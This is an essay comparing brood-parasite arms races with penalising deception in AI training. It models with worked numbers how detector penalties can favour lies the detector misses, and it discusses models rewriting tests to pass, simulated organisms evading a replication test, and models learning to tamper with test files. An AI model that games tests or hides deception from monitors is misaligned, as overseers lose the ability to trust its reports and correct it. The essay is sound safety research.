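# Does penalising caught deception breed subtler deceivers? Biological arms races and AI training compared

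## Arms races in nature and deception penalties in training

An evolutionary arms race is a series of adaptations and counter-adaptations between two lineages, in which each change on one side alters what natural selection favours on the other. Some of the best-studied races involve deception. A cuckoo lays an egg that resembles those of another species, the host species becomes better at spotting foreign eggs, and over many generations the cuckoo's eggs come to match more closely. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) follow a similar process when they reward a model for good responses, check those responses with a deception detector, and lower the reward for any it flags. Just as birds that rejected poor copies ended up facing better ones, developers who penalise clumsy deception may end up facing subtler deception. Whether they do depends on how many of the mechanisms behind the biological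 arms race are also present in training.

A deceiver here is an organism whose signals mislead others to its own advantage, or a model whose statements mislead others and earn it reward. The term does not imply intent, since a cuckoo's egg misleads without anyone having planned it. A detector is anything that separates deceptive cases from honest ones, such as a warbler's ability to recognise a foreign egg or a classifier that scores a model's answers.

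### The cuckoo and its host

The common cuckoo builds no nest and lays its eggs in the nests of smaller birds, the hosts, which incubate the eggs and raise the chicks. As Holleley, Grieve and colleagues (2022) explain in *Thicker eggshells are not predicted by host egg ejection behaviour*, the cuckoo nestling usually evicts or outcompetes the host's own nestlings, and the host typically fledges none of its young.

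Suppose that some hosts throw out an egg that looks odd, and others sit on whatever they find. If a cuckoo lays in their nests, the first kind may save their brood, while the second raise a cuckoo. Hosts that reject odd eggs therefore leave more young, and if the young take after their parents, rejection spreads. More hosts now throw out a pale blue egg laid among their speckled green ones, so a female cuckoo whose eggs happen to be greenish gets more of them accepted. Her daughters lay greenish eggs too. After enough generations, most cuckoos that use this host lay eggs that look much like the host's own.

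Comparisons across host species fit the arms-race account. The common cuckoo is divided into races that specialise on different hosts. Spottiswoode and Stevens (2011), in *How to evade a coevolving brood parasite*, cite earlier work showing that cuckoo races lay eggs more like their hosts' when those hosts reject foreign eggs more strongly. Where hosts accept foreign eggs, selection does not favour close mimicry, so *Experimental Shifts in Intraclutch Egg Color Variation Do Not Affect Egg Rejection* describes mimicry as unlikely to evolve there.

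Once parasites mimic a host's eggs well, the host can discriminate more finely or lay more distinctive eggs. Eggs are distinctive when each female's own eggs look alike but differ from those of other females of her species, so a parasite that matches one female mismatches her neighbour. Spottiswoode and Stevens compared the two defences in Zambia, in three species of small warbler that share a habitat with the cuckoo finch, a brood parasite that is not a true cuckoo. They measured how much eggs vary within each species on a scale that combines colour, brightness and pattern. The tawny-flanked prinia had the most varied eggs (0.651) and the crudest discrimination, while the red-faced cisticola had the least varied eggs (0.381) and the finest discrimination. In their simulations of parasites laying at random in each host's nests, the two strategies gave the hosts about the same advantage.

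Birds with individually distinctive eggs can detect even excellent mimicry. The African cuckoo's eggs match those of its host, the fork-tailed drongo, almost perfectly on average, and people at the nest sometimes overlook a cuckoo's egg until it hatches. Yet Lund, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *When perfection isn't enough*, predict that drongos reject 93.7% of them. A cuckoo cannot tailor its egg to the nest, and an egg that resembles the average drongo egg, or another drongo's egg, is a poor match for the eggs in that particular nest. The 93.7% comes from a simulation that pairs measured drongo and cuckoo eggs at random and applies a rejection model fitted to 114 field experiments, not from observed rejections of cuckoo eggs.

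Comparisons between species show how far arms races have gone, but only records over time can show one in progress. Spottiswoode and Stevens (2012), in *Host-Parasite Arms Races and Rapid Changes in Bird Egg Appearance*, analysed prinia and cuckoo finch eggs from a single location over 40 years. The eggs of both species became more varied in colour, and the parasites' eggs matched the colours of hosts from their own time more closely than those of hosts from other times. We would expect this pattern if the parasites were evolving to keep up with their hosts, although Spottiswoode and Stevens call the evidence correlational.

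### What a race needs

The general account comes from *Arms races between and within species* (1979), in which the zoologists Dawkins and Krebs described how an adaptation in one lineage can change the selection pressure on another and so produce a counter-adaptation. If each lineage affects the other in this way, the result may be runaway escalation. This requires several conditions, and the bird studies let us check them separately.

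**Heritable variation on both sides.** Cauchoix and Chaine (2016), in *How Can We Study the Evolution of Animal Minds?*, restate Darwin's requirements for a trait to evolve under selection: individuals differ in it, offspring inherit the difference, and the difference affects survival or reproduction. Cuckoo egg colour meets these requirements. On the Korean mainland, cuckoos lay blue eggs like those of the vinous-throated parrotbill, a host that rejects poor copies; on Jeju Island, they lay whitish eggs like the meadow bunting's. The two groups belong to different maternal lineages, according to *Ecological Context Constrains Host‐Associated Genetic Structure in the Common Cuckoo*, and daughters inherit their eggs' background colour from their mothers. Hosts also vary in whether they reject eggs, and genes determine this in American robins and gray catbirds, according to work cited in *Egg‐Inspection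 Frequency Predicts Egg Recognition but Not Ejection in a Cuckoo Host*.

How a trait is inherited also affects how fast it can change. Cuckoo finches inherit their egg patterns through a chromosome that only females carry, without the reshuffling of genes from two parents that occurs in their hosts, prinias. *Visual complexity of egg patterns predicts egg rejection according to Weber's law* suggests that this difference may be one reason the parasite's patterns are simpler than the host's.

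The two sides of an arms race need not exert equal selection on each other. Dawkins and Krebs's "life-dinner principle" holds that a lineage under strong selection may out-evolve one under weak selection, as when a rabbit that loses a chase dies but a fox that loses only misses its dinner. In brood parasitism, every cuckoo egg has to get past a host, but many hosts never meet a cuckoo. Lund and colleagues found cuckoo eggs in 17.3% of 196 drongo nests, probably an underestimate, since drongos may have thrown some out before anyone looked. By the life-dinner principle the cuckoo should be ahead, but the drongo seems to be, so the principle is a tendency at most.

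A trait that helps a deceiver evade detection can also arise for reasons other than an arms race. Many cuckoos lay thick-shelled eggs, which look like a counter-adaptation because a host would find them hard to puncture and remove. Holleley and colleagues tested this idea on four Australian cuckoo species. In their larger sample, the cuckoos' shells were thicker, relative to the host's, where the hosts mostly accept foreign eggs. Those hosts build domed nests, and a thick shell may help the egg survive the drop from the entrance. Similarly, if a model becomes a better liar after a round of penalties, the penalties may not be the cause.

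Hosts that throw out cuckoo eggs remove some eggs in a single season, but changing what cuckoos lay takes inheritance over many generations. *No evidence of host-specific egg mimicry in Asian koels* lists lack of time among the reasons mimicry has failed to evolve in some cases. Another is a parasite's use of several hosts with different eggs.

**Payoffs that depend on the other side's state.** Rejecting eggs benefits a host only when there are cuckoos about, because the host may throw out its own egg by mistake. At Wicken Fen in England, cuckoos parasitised 24% of reed warbler nests in 1985 and 1% in 2012. *Reed Warbler Hosts Fine-Tune their Defenses* (Thorogood and Davies, 2013) reports experiments that put painted model eggs into nests over that period. The warblers rejected 31 of 42 eggs that looked unlike their own in 1985–86, 32 of 126 in 1997 and 11 of 59 in 2012. Thorogood and Davies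 attribute the fall to birds adjusting their behaviour to the risk around them, not to genetic change, so a detector can adjust without evolving.

Arms races need not escalate forever. Dawkins and Krebs list several possible outcomes. One lineage may drive the other extinct, or reach an optimum that keeps the other from reaching its own. Both may settle at a local optimum, as flowers and bees have. The race may also cycle without a stable end.

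### How a penalty enters training

A language model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, its weights. For any prompt, the weights determine the probability of each possible next piece of text, and therefore of each possible response. A policy is the model viewed as a rule that assigns these probabilities to responses. Developers first fit the weights to a vast collection of text, which gives the model most of its abilities, including the ability to make false statements. Reward training then shifts the probabilities.

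Take a coding assistant with the instruction to repair a faulty program so that its tests pass. The training software draws, say, eight responses from the policy. Three repair the fault. Two admit that they could not. Three rewrite the tests so that the broken program passes, and report success. A scoring rule that checks only whether the tests pass gives 1 to the repairs and to the rewrites and 0 to the admissions, for an average of 0.75. The software then changes the weights a little for each response:

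Δθ = η · (R − b) · ∇ log π(y | x)

θ stands for the weights, x for the prompt, y for the response and π(y | x) for the probability that the policy gives to that response. R is the response's reward, b is a baseline such as the average reward of the eight responses, and η is a small step size. The last factor, the gradient, is the direction in which changing the weights raises log π(y | x) fastest. The update makes responses that scored above the baseline more probable and those that scored below it less probable. In the example, R − b is 1 − 0.75 = 0.25 for both repairs and rewrites and −0.75 for honest admissions, so the scoring rule pushes towards deception even before a detector is added.

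Now the developers add a detector, perhaps a second model that reads the edited files and flags signs of tampering. The penalty is a deduction:

R = task score − λ if the detector flags the response, and R = task score otherwise

where λ sets how much a flag costs. Flagged rewrites lose reward and so tend to lose probability, while a rewrite that the detector misses keeps its full score.

This loop repeats on two timescales. Within a training run, the software repeats it many times, each time sampling responses from the most recently updated policy. If the detector stays the same throughout, only the policy adapts. Across model releases, people find deceptive responses that the detector missed, retrain or replace it, and then train the next model, either from the old weights or from scratch. An arms race in Dawkins and Krebs's sense, in which each side changes in response to the other, requires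 this slower loop or a detector that developers update during the run.

Reward training is a form of selection, if selection means any process that makes some variants more common because of how they score. It differs from natural selection in that all of a model's responses come from one set of weights, which could matter a great deal. When a warbler throws out a blue egg, the greenish egg in the next nest doesn't change. But a training update that makes flagged rewrites less probable will usually also change the probability of rewrites that the detector missed. It may or may not make those less probable too.

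| Part | Cuckoo and host | Model in training | Is the counterpart sound? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceiver | Cuckoos, through their eggs | The policy, through its responses | Doubtful: many birds compete, but a run usually adjusts one set of weights |
| Detector | The host's recognition of eggs | A classifier, a second model or a human reviewer | Doubtful: a host pays for errors with its brood, whereas people decide when to change a classifier |
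| Variation | Differences between females' eggs | Differences between sampled responses | Fair for behaviour the policy already produces, doubtful for new forms |
| Inheritance | Genes | Weights that carry over from update to update | Fair within a run, doubtful across releases |
| Generation | One breeding cycle | An update, a run or a release | Doubtful: three candidates, of very different lengths |
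| Payoff | Surviving young | Reward | Doubtful: with a fixed detector and scoring rule, a response's reward need not depend on how common deception is |

### The claim that mitigation breeds covert deception, and three things it could mean

In *AI Deception*, a November 2025 survey of the field, Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues already assert the analogy in strong terms. They write that mitigation strategies "act as environmental selection pressures" and lead models to evolve more covert and adaptive deception. They describe a co-evolutionary arms race in which efforts to make models safe speed up the development of more sophisticated deceit, so fixed defences will not suffice.

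Chen and colleagues take their definition of deception from the study of animal signals, including work by Krebs and Dawkins, and it applies to both animals and AI models. A signal is deceptive if it leads the receiver to a belief that differs from the sender's, the receiver acts reasonably on that belief, and the action benefits or could benefit the sender. The definition doesn't require intent, but it doesn't count every false statement as deception either. A model that invents a reference because it lacks the real one has made an error. Chen and colleagues would call it deception only if the false output recurs reliably, becomes more likely the more it benefits the model, and demonstrably shapes what the receiver believes and does. One of their examples of deception is rewriting tests to pass a coding evaluation.

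The claim about selection is less developed than the definition. It appears in a diagram caption and in a short passage on what Chen and colleagues call a "cat-and-mouse game", which doesn't clearly separate two causes. The first is growing capability, since a more able model can find new ways to deceive whether or not anyone penalised the old ones. The second, and the only one that is an arms race, is the monitoring itself, which may favour deception aimed at the monitor. For this they cite experiments by other teams. The survey also says that deception may emerge under many kinds of training "unless explicitly penalized", so it treats penalties as both a remedy and a source of the problem. The two positions are compatible, but an estimate of the size of each effect is still needed.

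The word "covert", or "subtler", is also ambiguous. Suppose that before training, 100 of a model's 1,000 responses are deceptive. Of these, 80 are of a crude kind that a detector nearly always catches, and 20 are of a kind that it nearly always misses. After a round of penalties, an observer who reports that the remaining deception is subtler could mean any of the following.

*Filtering* means that the deception that remains is harder to catch on average. Suppose there are 80 crude cases and 20 subtle ones, and all but 10 of the crude cases are removed. The subtle share rises from a fifth to two thirds, although the total has dropped from 100 to 30 and nothing has become more deceptive. A host bird does this to cuckoo eggs in a single afternoon. The cuckoos haven't changed, but the eggs still in nests match the host's eggs better on average than all the eggs the cuckoos laid.

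*Growth* means that the total amount of hard-to-catch deception rises. For example, subtle cases might rise from 20 to 50 while crude ones fall from 80 to 10, which would still reduce total deception from 100 to 60. Among cuckoos, growth requires that females whose eggs closely match the host's leave more daughters than before, and that those daughters inherit the trait.

*Novelty* means that new forms appear, as when a mutation produces an egg colour that no cuckoo had laid before. A model might leave the tests unchanged and write a program that detects when it is being tested. Novelty is the hardest of the three to establish, because a behaviour missing from 1,000 samples may still have had a probability of one in 100,000. Its later spread would then be the growth of a rare behaviour that already existed.

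All three outcomes would reduce the number of flags from the detector that sets the reward, so developers cannot tell from those flags which one has happened. To tell them apart, they need to count deception by other means, such as human review or a held-out detector, which they use to check the trained model but never to set its reward.

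## What a penalty on caught deception selects for

Suppose a model can answer a question honestly, with a crude lie that the detector tends to catch, or with a subtle lie that it tends to miss. An honest answer earns a reward of 1, an uncaught lie earns 2 and a caught lie earns −1. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) used these payoffs in an experiment with a lie detector. The uncaught lie earns most because the people who score the answers prefer it when they don't notice anything wrong, much as a client prefers a programmer who claims to have fixed a bug to one who admits failing to fix it. In the reward formula given earlier, a lie has a task score of 2 and a flag subtracts λ = 3.

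### The break-even catch rate

If the detector catches every lie with the same probability t, a lie earns 2 with probability 1 − t and −1 with probability t:

expected reward for lying = 2(1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t

Lying earns more reward than honesty on average only when 2 − 3t exceeds 1, which means t is below one third. Even a poor detector that catches 40% of lies lowers the average reward for lying to 0.8, so honesty earns more. Developers can also make up for a weak detector with a heavier penalty. The break-even catch rate is 1/λ, so if the penalty is 10 instead of 3, catching slightly more than a tenth of lies is enough. Ticket inspectors rely on the same arithmetic when they check few passengers but impose heavy fines.

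False alarms somewhat increase the share of lies the detector must catch to make honesty the better strategy. If the detector also flags a share f of honest answers, and nobody reviews the flags before the penalty applies, honesty earns 1 − 3f and lying earns more whenever t − f is below one third. With a false positive rate of 10%, the detector has to catch more than 43% of lies.

All of this assumes that every lie is equally likely to be caught. If the detector instead always catches crude lies and never catches subtle ones, a crude lie earns −1, while a subtle lie earns 2 however large the penalty is. If 99 of every 100 lies are crude, the detector has a true positive rate of 99%, nearly three times the break-even rate, but a subtle lie still earns more than any other answer. Cundy and Gleave acknowledge that lying remains optimal in their setup as long as the detector misses the lie.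 In their experiments, policies trained on their own samples mostly lied when the true positive rate was below about 70%.

Most detectors will fall between these cases. If one catches 95% of crude lies and 20% of subtle ones, the crude lie earns −0.85 on average and the subtle lie 1.4. Developers could deter the subtle lie too by raising λ above 5, but this would also increase the penalty for every false alarm. Deterrence therefore depends on the lowest catch rate among the kinds of lie the policy can produce, not the average, and developers may not know about the kind that is caught least often.

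### How far the policy moves

The payoffs show which answer pays best, but not how often a trained model will give it. Developers seldom let a policy chase reward without limit, because it can end up producing strange text that happens to score well. They charge it for moving away from a reference model, usually a copy from before reward training. This is KL regularisation (after Kullback and Leibler, whose measure of the distance between two sets of probabilities it uses), and training then aims to maximise

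Σ πᵢ Rᵢ − b · Σ πᵢ log(πᵢ / pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the probability of behaviour i in the reference model, πᵢ is its new probability and Rᵢ is its reward. The letter b now stands for the regularisation strength instead of the baseline in the update rule.

At the best mix, moving a sliver of probability from one behaviour to another cannot raise the total. A little more of behaviour i adds Rᵢ − b log(πᵢ / pᵢ) − b, so this quantity has to be equal for all three behaviours. Solving for πᵢ gives

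πᵢ = pᵢ · exp(Rᵢ / b) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. The new probability is the old one times a factor that grows exponentially with reward, and a small b makes the factor steeper.

Take a reference model that is honest 90% of the time, lies crudely 9.9% of the time and lies subtly 0.1% of the time. At b = 1 the three factors are about 2.7, 0.37 and 7.4. Multiplying gives 244.6, 3.6 and 0.74, and dividing by their sum gives 98.2%, 1.5% and 0.3%. The same sum for other values of b gives very different models:

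| Strength b | Honest | Crude lies | Subtle lies | Share of lies that the detector catches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 90% | 9.9% | 0.1% | 99% |
| 1 | 98.2% | 1.5% | 0.3% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 99.0% | 0.2% | 0.8% | 20% |
| 0.2 | 85.8% | almost none | 14.2% | almost none |
| 0.147 | 50% | almost none | 50% | almost none |
| 0.1 | 3.9% | almost none | 96.1% | almost none |

Subtle lies overtake honesty at b = 1 / ln 900, or about 0.147, where 900 is the starting ratio of honest answers to subtle lies. Because the crossover depends on the logarithm of this ratio, rarity gives limited protection. If subtle lies began a hundred times rarer, at one answer in 100,000, the crossover would fall only to about 0.088.

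As b falls and the regularisation weakens, the total share of answers that are lies first drops, to about 1% near b = 0.57, because training removes crude lies faster than it adds subtle ones. The share then rises, and below about b = 0.22 the model lies more often than it did before training. Developers who loosened the regularisation a little and saw honesty improve could not tell from that result that loosening it further could undo the gain.

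The last column shows the detector's true positive rate dropping from 99% to 83%, to 20% and then to almost nothing, even though the detector in this example never changes. The rate depends on the mix of lies as well as the detector, and training against the detector changes that mix. A true positive rate that developers measured before the run can therefore be badly out of date by the end of it.

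The penalty's effect depends on the strength of the regularisation, b. Without a detector, every lie would earn 2, and at b = 1 the model would lie in 23.2% of its answers, with subtle lies in 0.23%. The penalty cuts total lying to 1.8% and raises subtle lying only to 0.30%, which seems worthwhile. At b = 0.1, the model without a detector would lie in 99.96% of its answers, with subtle lies in only 1.0%. Adding the penalty lowers total lying only to 96.1% and makes nearly all of the lies subtle. When the regularisation is that weak, the reward for uncaught lies keeps the model lying, and the penalty mainly shifts it from crude lies to subtle ones.

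These are toy values and aren't comparable with the coefficient in any experiment. Only the ratio of rewards to b matters, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving b. Cundy and Gleave's default coefficient is also 0.1, but the match isn't meaningful, because their training method rescales rewards within each group of sampled answers and their policies choose among countless possible responses. The formula also gives an end point that a short run may never reach. It multiplies the old probabilities, so a behaviour whose probability starts at exactly zero stays at zero.

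### When lies share machinery

The three-behaviour model treats crude and subtle lies as separate behaviours, so making one less probable affects the other only because the probabilities have to add up to 1. A language model produces all its answers from one set of weights, so a penalty on crude lies could reduce subtle ones too.

Animal and plant breeders have long had to deal with the same complication. Suppose that the genes that make a cuckoo's egg greener also make it larger. If hosts reject pale eggs, the eggs will become greener and also larger, even if size makes no difference to the hosts. Quantitative geneticists predict such side effects with the multivariate breeder's equation, also known as the Lande equation:

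Δz = Gβ

Δz lists the change in each trait's average over one generation. β lists the selection gradients, which measure how much fitness changes when one trait changes and the others stay the same. G is a table of variances, which measure the heritable variation in each trait, and covariances, which measure how much the traits vary together. With two traits, the change in each is its variance times its own selection gradient, plus the covariance times the other trait's selection gradient (LibreTexts, *The Response of Multiple Traits to Selection*).

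Let the traits be the tendency to lie crudely and the tendency to lie subtly, with variances of 1, so that the covariance is simply the correlation r. The penalty puts selection of −1 on crude lying. Because uncaught lies pay, subtle lying has selection of +0.3. Then

change in crude lying = −1 + 0.3r

change in subtle lying = 0.3 − r

At r = 0.5, subtle lying falls by 0.2. Selection on subtle lying itself favours it, but the fall in crude lying reduces it by more. At r = 0.1, subtle lying rises by 0.2, and at r = 0.3 it doesn't change. Crude lying falls by 0.85 at r = 0.5 and by 0.97 at r = 0.1, so a developer who counted only crude lies could hardly tell these two cases apart. The correlation could even be negative, if giving up clumsy lies made a model more careful in general. At r = −0.2, subtle lying would rise by 0.5.

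It isn't obvious that an equation about populations of animals should apply to a single set of weights, but one step of gradient training has the same form. Let c and s be the model's tendencies to lie crudely and subtly, both of which depend on its weights θ. A small training step moves the weights in the direction that raises reward:

Δθ = η(β_c ∇c + β_s ∇s)

The resulting change in s is ∇s · Δθ ≈ η(β_s ∇s·∇s + β_c ∇s·∇c) to first order. This is the breeder's equation again, with products of gradients in place of genetic variances and covariances. If both gradients have length 1, r is the cosine of the angle between them. It is near 1 if the weight changes that reduce crude lying are nearly the same as those that would reduce subtle lying, and near 0 if the two sets of changes are largely unrelated. So r can in principle be measured in a model, at least for specified samples of crude and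 subtle lies.

Walsh (2016) cautions in *Univariate and Multivariate Selection* that the starting variances are usually good enough to predict a few generations of selection, but lose essentially all their predictive power once selection has substantially changed how common the different gene variants are. Similarly, in training, the correlation may change as the weights move, and the two pressures do change. In the three-behaviour model, the pressure on a behaviour is its probability times the gap between its reward and the average reward. At the start this is −0.18 for crude lies and +0.0012 for subtle ones. The pressure against crude lies is about 150 times as strong, so a correlation of 0.01 would be enough to reduce subtle lying too. Once crude lies have fallen to 0.01% of answers, with subtle lies still at 0.1%, the pressure in favour of subtle lies is about five times the pressure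 against crude ones, and no correlation could outweigh it.

Shared machinery may therefore delay the growth of subtle lying without preventing it. The formula for the best mix under KL regularisation doesn't contain r, so a model flexible enough to separate the two kinds of lie would reach the same mix, but more slowly. The delay could still matter a great deal, because if subtle lies become so rare early in a run that the training software never samples one, later updates have none to reinforce.

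### Yudkowsky against Pope and Belrose

Two well-known positions on this question are, in effect, claims about these quantities. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives the pessimistic one in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal. He writes that training against a detector of unaligned thoughts produces partly more aligned thoughts and partly "unaligned thoughts that are harder to detect".

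Read literally, this is hard to dispute, because the +0.3 is there at every value of r, so some of the pressure always favours lies that the detector misses. But "partly" leaves open which effect is larger. Given the pressures assumed here, subtle lying increases on balance only if r is below 0.3. Elsewhere in the list, Yudkowsky gives a reason to expect a low r. He considers training a weaker system against simulated betrayal in a toy setting, and expects the result to be "local patches" that break when a far more capable system meets new situations. Such a patch corresponds to a low r because it removes the behaviour that training punished but leaves similar behaviours in place.

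*Deep Deceptiveness* argues more fully for the same conclusion. It holds that an AI deceives because deceiving people would in fact advance its objectives. As the AI acquires more general ways of thinking, these can combine to exploit that fact even though none of them looks deceptive by itself, so deception isn't a simple property of thoughts that training could find and delete. If this is right, training against every recognisable sign of deceptiveness removes the signs, but deceiving people would still advance the AI's objectives.

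*Thoughts On (Solving) Deep Deception* supports this with a case that involved no thinking. Around 2000, the computer scientist Charles Ofria was studying simulated organisms and wanted to limit how fast they replicated. His program moved each new mutant into a separate test environment, measured its replication rate and deleted it if it replicated faster than its parent. Organisms evolved that stopped replicating in the test environment and started again outside it. When Ofria made the test harder to recognise, organisms appeared that sped up at random and so passed some of the time. The case is strong evidence that selecting against what a detector catches can produce evasion without intent. But it is weak evidence about r in a language model, because Ofria's organisms each had their own genome and changed by random mutation, while a gradient update adjusts all the weights of one model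 together.

Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose base their optimism on that difference. In a passage from their essay "AI is easy to control", quoted in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (Byrnes, 2023), they consider an AI that is secretly planning to kill its user. They argue that gradient descent would make such planning less likely, because it can dismantle the circuitry behind the plot and rebuild it into circuits that "directly improve performance". A cuckoo's host sees only the egg and a parent sees only what a child does, but gradient training computes an adjustment for every weight, including those behind a plan that the model never reveals, so hiding a plan does little to protect it from training.

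The argument doesn't require anyone to understand the weights. *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* objects that having a model's weights is very different from knowing what is going on in them. This is true, and it matters for anyone hoping to find a plot by reading the weights. But Belrose, in a comment on Byrnes's post, says the claim is about optimisers that directly update the network's circuitry, which they can do whether or not people can interpret the result. Conjecture's *Gradient hacking is extremely difficult* lends some support. It argues that a malign part of a network could hardly steer gradient descent towards its own ends, and its author tried and failed to build toy examples by hand. The author concedes that this failure may show a lack of creativity. Conjecture's argument also concerns supervised learning on independent examples, whereas in reward training the model's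 own answers become the training data.

The value of r that Pope and Belrose need depends on whether the hidden behaviour is rewarded. A murder plot that stays secret throughout training gets no reward, so selection on it is 0 instead of +0.3, its change is −r, and any positive correlation with something that training penalises will shrink it. It may shrink even at r = 0, because it occupies weights that could be used to increase reward. For a subtle lie that gets a reward of 2, r has to exceed 0.3 for it to shrink. Gradient descent's ability to adjust every weight is not reassuring in this case, because the same precise adjustments strengthen whatever circuitry produces the better-rewarded lie, so the circuits that "directly improve performance" may be the deceptive ones.

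The AI researcher Sam Marks makes nearly this distinction in another comment on Byrnes's post. He agrees that gradient training probably makes it harder for a model to sustain thinking that isn't directly useful for reward. But he worries about reward that favours looking good to evaluators over being good, in which case "good priors won't save us". He adds that training will favour tricking the overseer only once a model can do it well. In the terms used here, the selection on subtle lying may be close to 0 for a weak model, whose attempts at subtlety mostly fail, and well above 0.3 for a strong one.

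Even the easier case, a plot that training does not reward, is disputed. *Some quick thoughts on “AI is easy to control”* argues that a capable agent with almost any goal will see that it has to score well for now, and will do so. Gradient descent then improves the agent's ability to score, but nothing pushes it to alter the goal. This implies that the correlation r between goals and scored behaviour is close to zero, and that an unwanted goal does not reduce performance. Byrnes points out that people can harbour a secret desire for years without their brains overwriting it. He suspects that brains edit desires by a cruder method than gradient descent, so he takes the example to limit which kinds of AI the argument applies to. For systems trained like current language models, he finds both the optimists' and the pessimists' views plausible.

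The best evidence for a high r may be the way neural networks generalise. Belrose and Pope's later essay *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* discusses a network that learned four-digit addition from 992 examples out of 100 million possible pairs. A vast number of functions would fit those examples and fail on other sums, yet networks trained on the problem generalise. By analogy, a model that loses reward for a few thousand crude lies might well learn to stop lying, including in ways the detector would miss. However, the addition examples were all correct. When a detector misses subtle lies, training includes examples in which lying is rewarded more than honesty, and "don't lie" fits the rewards less well than "don't tell crude lies". The essay also reports that researchers have trained networks to score almost perfectly on their training data and no better than chance on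 other data, by explicitly rewarding failure on the other data. A reward of 2 for an uncaught lie also explicitly rewards the unwanted behaviour.

Neither side gives a measured value of r. Pope and Belrose have the stronger argument about deception that earns no reward during training, at least for models that are trained by gradient descent and whose goals affect their scores. Their argument offers little reassurance about deception that earns more reward than honesty, and Yudkowsky's warning applies there unless the two kinds of deception rely on many of the same mechanisms within the model.

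### Why filtering is easy and growth is not

Filtering, in which the remaining lies become harder to catch on average, happens whenever the detector catches crude lies more often than subtle ones and the two are otherwise equally rewarding. Under KL regularisation, training multiplies the ratio of subtle to crude lies by exp((R_subtle − R_crude) / b). With the payoffs used here that is exp(3/b), or about 20 at b = 1. The reward for honesty doesn't affect this factor.

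Training multiplies the ratio of subtle lies to honest answers by exp((R_subtle − R_honest) / b), so this ratio grows only if subtle lies earn more than honest answers. Suppose developers changed the scoring rule so that an uncaught lie earned 0.5 instead of 2, while an honest answer still earned 1 and a caught lie −1. At b = 1, subtle lies would fall from 0.1% of answers to 0.07%, but their share of all lies would rise from 1% to about 4%.

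If subtle lies receive exactly the same reward as honest answers, they can gain only a proportional share of the probability that crude lies lose. They therefore rise from 0.1% of answers to at most 0.11%, however long training continues and however weak the regularisation is.

This asymmetry remains even when the two kinds of lying share machinery. In the two-trait example, the change in subtle lying minus the change in crude lying is 1.3(1 − r), which is positive whenever the correlation r is below 1. Subtle lying increases only when r is below 0.3. Between 0.3 and 1, both kinds decrease, but subtle lying decreases less.

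Ofria's organisms had evolved to pass his test because fast replication still gave them an advantage once the test was over. He eventually fixed this by tracking replication rates along each lineage and eliminating, in real time, any organism that would have out-replicated its ancestors. Slowing down for a test no longer benefited an organism, because it could not speed up again afterwards.

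## Where new forms of deception come from

Training can reward only the lies that a model tells. So whether penalties make subtle deception more common depends partly on whether the model ever deceives subtly during training.

### Mutation and sampling

New egg colours in a cuckoo population begin with mutations, which are errors in copying DNA. Mutations arise whether or not they are useful, so the supply of useful ones depends heavily on how many birds are born. If a mutation that makes a cuckoo's egg look more like the host's occurs once in ten million births, a population with a million births a year will wait about ten years for it, and may then lose it if the one bird that carries it dies young.

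A language model produces variants by sampling, and a behaviour with probability p appears at least once in N sampled responses with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. In a run of 150,000 responses, a kind of lie that makes up one response in a thousand will appear about 150 times. One that makes up one response in 100,000 has a 78% chance of appearing at least once. One that makes up one in ten million has a 1.5% chance, so the run will probably end before the reward can act on it.

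Sampling resembles mutation up to this point, but it is much less blind. A model's probabilities come from a vast collection of human writing, which contains plenty of excuses and half-truths, so a sampled response is far more likely to be a plausible lie than a mutation is to improve a cuckoo's egg. Reinforcing one response also usually makes similar responses more probable, whereas a mutation towards greener eggs doesn't make another such mutation more likely. And while a cuckoo can't plan its eggs, a capable model that reasons in writing before it answers may work out a new form of deception from the information it has about the task and the checks on it.

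Researchers disagree about whether reward training can produce behaviour that the model lacked before. Most of the evidence comes from mathematics, where a program can check the answers. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compared models before and after such training, counting a problem as solved if any of a model's sampled answers was right. The trained models did better with only a few samples per problem, but the original models overtook them with tens or hundreds. Training had apparently made existing solutions more frequent and some rare ones rarer. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) also cites earlier work in which reward training amplified behaviours already present from pretraining. If deception follows the same pattern, much of the deception that looks new after a round of penalties is a rare behaviour that has become more common.

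By contrast, *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that by improving at small sub-tasks it can already solve, a model becomes able to assemble long chains of reasoning that it did not produce before. To see why this is plausible, suppose a convincing cover story takes five independent steps, and the model gets each one right one time in ten. It then gets all five right in one response in 100,000. If training raises its success rate on each step to 60%, it gets all five right in almost 8% of responses. None of the steps has to be deceptive. Keeping a long answer consistent and anticipating a reader's questions are skills that also earn reward in honest work, so a penalty on deception would do little to hold them back.

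The two positions are closer than they look, since a behaviour with a probability of one in a billion is absent in practice. Developers need to know how quickly training can make such a behaviour likely enough to occur, and mathematics benchmarks don't measure that for deception.

### How a few examples can seed a behaviour

Variants can also come from other models. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) sets models an arithmetic puzzle in which they must combine given numbers to reach a target. One file holds the puzzle and the model's answer, and another holds the test. The model can edit both, so it can pass by solving the puzzle or by tampering with either file. The reward depends only on whether the test passes, while the researchers check the arithmetic separately. The experiment has no detector or penalty, which makes it useful for studying where cheating comes from.

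Khalifa and colleagues first put eight off-the-shelf models through reward training, and only two learned to cheat. They then gave the other six supervised training, in which a model learns to imitate example responses, using about 15,600 solutions by o4-mini, a stronger model from OpenAI. o4-mini occasionally cheated when it couldn't solve a puzzle. The researchers kept every solution that passed the test, as is common practice, so about 1.2% of the examples, or fewer than 200, contained cheating.

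After this step the models still hardly ever cheated, so a developer who tested them at this point would have seen almost nothing wrong. Reward training then amplified the behaviour in most of the larger models within a few hundred steps. Qwen2.5-7B, which had not cheated before the supervised step, went on to cheat on 96% of puzzles when it gave its most probable answer. Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero even with the examples, which Khalifa and colleagues tentatively attribute to differences in its earlier training.

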